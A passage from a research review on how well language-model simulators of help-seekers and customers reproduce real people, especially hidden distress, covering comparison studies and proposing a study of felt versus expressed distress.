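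This shows that the simulated patients sound the way their diagnoses suggest, but a depressed patient who masked distress well would use fewer sad words and so score as less realistic. Trust and anticipation were the leading emotions in the human recordings. People may sound more composed than a diagnosis implies, or the recordings may cover too many problems for sadness to stand out. Rizzi and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative only, because the recordings don't separate disorders and are in English, while the simulated sessions are in Italian.

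Their results also hint that the patients may have been too easy. They instructed the trainee to be about as skilled as real community clinicians, who averaged 31 out of 66 on a standard rating of therapy skill. The trainee scored 30 in live speech, but it averaged between 41 and 56 in the other six conditions. But a lenient supervisor would also produce high scores, and in those six conditions a single model played all three roles.

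Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, compared 58 real therapy sessions from public videos with ten sets of 58 conversations written by a language model. They scored the emotional tone of every run of ten words and measured how quickly each client returned to their usual tone after a swing. The synthetic clients recovered faster in all ten comparisons, which fits the complaint that simulated seekers are too easily comforted.

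The team also correlated the clients' tone over the course of a session.

| Pairs of clients | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 0.014 |
| Real and real | 0.015 |
| Synthetic and synthetic | 0.215 |

Real clients resemble each other no more closely than they resemble synthetic clients, so the near-zero correlation between the two groups does not show that the simulator failed. There is no standard emotional course for a simulator to reproduce. A useful test has to compare the simulator with a particular person who has just received a particular reply, or compare how much real and synthetic clients vary.

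Both studies measure only what clients said, so they cannot show whether a client who sounded calm felt calm.

### When people play the seeker

Role-players can report what their character is hiding. The counsellors who played difficult seekers for Yang and colleagues could have noted beside each message how distressed the character felt, which would let researchers compare felt distress with expressed distress. These notes would still reflect the counsellors' theory of how clients behave. Yang and colleagues point out that even expert role-play cannot reproduce the history and stakes of real counselling.

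Role-play does allow a direct comparison between people and models playing the same role. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) analysed 64 chats in which a student played the client and 74 in which Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, did. Both sets used student counsellors and the same case studies. A language model classified every sentence by its purpose.

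| Share of sentences | Student as client | Model as client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores or explains the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client works on solutions | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Client closes the conversation | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Counsellor reflects facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counsellor steers the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |

Rudolph and colleagues think the simulated clients spent less time on the problem because they disclosed it so readily. The counsellors also asked human clients more detailed questions about what the clients had already tried. A seeker who hides nothing can therefore make a supporter's skill at drawing people out look unnecessary.

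The two sets of chats took place on different platforms, and some of the students who met the simulated client came from another university programme, so some differences between the chats may not be due to the simulated client. The student clients were also acting, so the comparison is better evidence about disclosure than about felt distress.

### MIMESIS and users' private thoughts

The private notes users write while chatting are the most direct evidence of their inner state. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a simulator on such notes. They first trained a model on 21.2 million examples to predict what users type next, then used the conversations and private notes from ThoughtTrace to teach it to write a private thought before each message.

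They also had GPT-5.6 search those conversations for awkward behaviour, and sorted the results into 13 types. The most common, at 40.7%, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included refusing to clarify a request, changing the requirements and abandoning an unfinished discussion.

The simulator practised these behaviours as a customer talking to a support agent. Each conversation assigned one behaviour or, in a third of cases, none. GPT-5.5 scored whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a suitable point ($p$), whether it seemed natural ($n$) and whether it fitted the facts of the case ($c$). The reward was

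$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5},$$

halved if the simulated customer described the behaviour instead of showing it. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a customer who contradicts the facts of the case but is otherwise perfect still earns 0.9.

The reward's timing term is promising for masking, since a polite lie has to come at the right moment. But the reward uses GPT-5.5's judgment of which moment is right and doesn't compare the timing with a person's. None of the 13 behaviours involves pretending to be satisfied, so masking would have to be added as a fourteenth, supported by notes from distressed people.

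To test whether MIMESIS behaves like real customers, Phan and colleagues used a comparison from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Zhou's team had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators interacting with the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than people, rarely showed realistic frustration and rated the agent too generously afterwards.

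Phan and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading chat models played the customer. Averaged over groups of easier and harder tasks, the agent's success rate with MIMESIS differed from its rate with people by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer. The agent's success rates with separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points.

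Yet the same simulator scored only 52 out of 100 for matching people's communication style, slightly below GPT-5.5's 55 and far below the 87 for people compared with each other. So it reproduced how hard customers are to serve without writing much like them. Success in customer service can be measured objectively by checking whether the agent changed the right records. An evaluation of emotional support would need to measure felt distress instead.

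Phan and colleagues also used MIMESIS to train agents. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 on nine simulators that it had not encountered in training, while one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 on the same simulators, which were also new to it. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent raised the average to 31.1. An agent could learn from such notes that a masking seeker's "thanks, that helped" was untrue. But the notes would only be as good as the simulated thoughts, and Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents on people.

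### Does the simulator predict what happens to people?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and asked 283 people to compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages to the untrained one in 58%.

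This is a strong design because a simulator's realism matters only if it changes what happens to real users. But the tasks were ordinary ones, such as writing and editing, and people judged which assistant they preferred. In emotional support, people could prefer a supporter who is pleasant but does not relieve their distress.

Expert opinions about whether a simulator is useful need the same kind of test. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated patients alone did not improve counselling skills and may have reduced empathy, while practice with AI feedback did help.

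The ideal study of support chatbots would have real and simulated seekers talk to the same chatbots, then check whether the simulator ranks the chatbots in the same order as people's later symptoms do. *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025) has part of this design. Its systems talked to simulated clients built from 260 ESConv profiles and to 200 people, 20 for each system. Researchers can therefore compare the two rankings, although most of the people were college students and their problems may not have resembled those in the profiles.

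A closer comparison between simulated and real people is possible with smokers who want to quit. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 83 simulated smokers built from real smokers' conversations with a counselling chatbot. The simulated smokers then talked to the same chatbot. The simulator reveals at most one hidden motive or obstacle per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for it. The experiment compares this simulator with a simpler one across three counsellors. The same data would also allow a comparison of each simulated smoker with the real smoker it was based on.

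*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of what appears to be the same chatbot on 106 smokers. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 0–10 scale. If the simulated smokers became more motivated in the same cases where the real ones gained confidence, that would be good evidence for the simulator. But confidence about quitting is not distress, and smokers may have less reason to hide it.

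Researchers can also test a simulator against completed trials. After talking to the chatbots from Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, a good simulator should rate the relationship-seeking ones as more likeable but no more helpful, as people did. It should also predict the lasting benefit of the structured chatbot session for breakup distress. These tests would be inexpensive, but the language model may have been trained on the published results, so unpublished trials would be a fairer test.

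### A direct test of the gap

None of these methods records felt and expressed distress together, message by message. A study could do so as follows.

People with a current problem talk to a chatbot. After each message, they privately rate their distress from 0 to 100 on a form that the chatbot never receives. Several raters then read the conversation up to that message and score how distressed the person sounds. The raters need instructions not to guess at hidden feelings, because guessing would shrink the gap between their scores and the private ratings.

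The simulator gets a profile of the same person and the same conversation so far, and generates a level of felt distress and the next message. The raters score that message without knowing whether a person wrote it. Repeating this several times at each point in the conversation allows for the different answers the person might have given.

The average gap is a poor measure of success. In this invented example, a person hides most of his distress in the fourth and fifth of six messages.

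| Seeker | Gap at each message | Average gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0, 0, 10, 40, 40, 5 | 15.8 | – |
| Simulator with a fixed gap | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| Simulator that hides nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Simulator with similar timing | 0, 5, 15, 35, 40, 10 | 17.5 | 3.3 |

The simulator with a fixed gap has almost exactly the right average gap, but is no more accurate from message to message than one that never masks. A simulator can also get the gap right when its felt and expressed distress are both 20 points too low, because the errors cancel. Researchers should therefore report felt distress, expressed distress, and the gap between them. They should also report how closely two groups of raters agree, since no simulator can be expected to match people more closely than the two groups match each other.

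Randomising some of the supporter's replies would show which ones cause the gap between expressed and felt distress. At one point in the conversation, the supporter could reassure half the participants and ask the other half about what they had just said. If reassurance lowers people's expressed distress by 15 points and their felt distress by 5, the simulator should show a similar difference. These measurements would replace the guesses of 2 and 8 points.

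If people rate their distress after every message, the ratings may change the conversation by keeping their attention on the feeling or making a polite lie more awkward. A comparison group that rates only at the beginning and end would reveal a large effect. People may not be fully honest in their private ratings either, and the ratings miss distress that people don't recognize in themselves. An interview the next day might catch some of these cases.

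Two hundred participants would be enough for a first estimate of how often people end by falsely claiming to feel better. If 10% did so, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But those 20 people would be too few to show how politeness, tiredness and fear lead to different lies.

### Simulators that mask too much

A simulated seeker built to mask its distress may mask too much. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions written by hand made simulated users exaggerate the requested behaviour, by an amount that depended on the underlying model. A model told to play down its distress might do so in every message.

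The share of seekers who mask matters as much as how strongly they do it. Suppose that a remark about being up late is three times as likely from someone who falsely says he feels better as from someone who means it. If a share $q$ of such claims are false, the chance that this one is false is

$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)}.$$

In a simulator where half the claims are false, the remark makes it 75% likely that a claim is false, so a supporter is right to doubt the claim. If only one in ten claims is false among real people, the same remark makes it 25% likely. A supporter trained on that simulator would then be wrong about three of every four real people it suspected.

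Being disbelieved is unpleasant, and it could teach people to leave sooner or to invent a problem that satisfies the chatbot. Chatbots can make this mistake often, as MentalAED's interviewer did when it recognised fewer than half of its healthy patients as healthy. The gap test would show what share of help-seekers mask their distress, provided it also recruits people with mild problems and doesn't select for secretiveness. Until then, developers could train supporters with several shares of masking seekers and measure how often each version presses someone who is fine.

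### Collecting private ratings from distressed people

The gap test needs people who are actually upset, and their private ratings might show that someone is in danger. Researchers would have to respond to a rating of 100 or a note about suicide. But if participants know that a high rating will bring a phone call, some will lower it, for the same reason that clients hide suicidal thoughts from therapists. Researchers should still tell participants beforehand exactly what would trigger a response, and accept that this will make some ratings less honest.

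A first study should probably exclude people at immediate risk and use only supporter replies that a reasonable helper might give. Its results would provide little evidence about how suicidal people mask their distress, so developers should not assume that a simulator validated on breakups and work stress also represents this group.

The data would be unusually sensitive, because each record pairs what someone chose to say with what they chose to hide. A program trained on these records might learn to detect hidden distress in other people's messages, which would interest employers, insurers and chatbot developers. Participants should be able to delete their conversations and ratings afterwards, and to allow their use for testing simulators but not for training such a detector.
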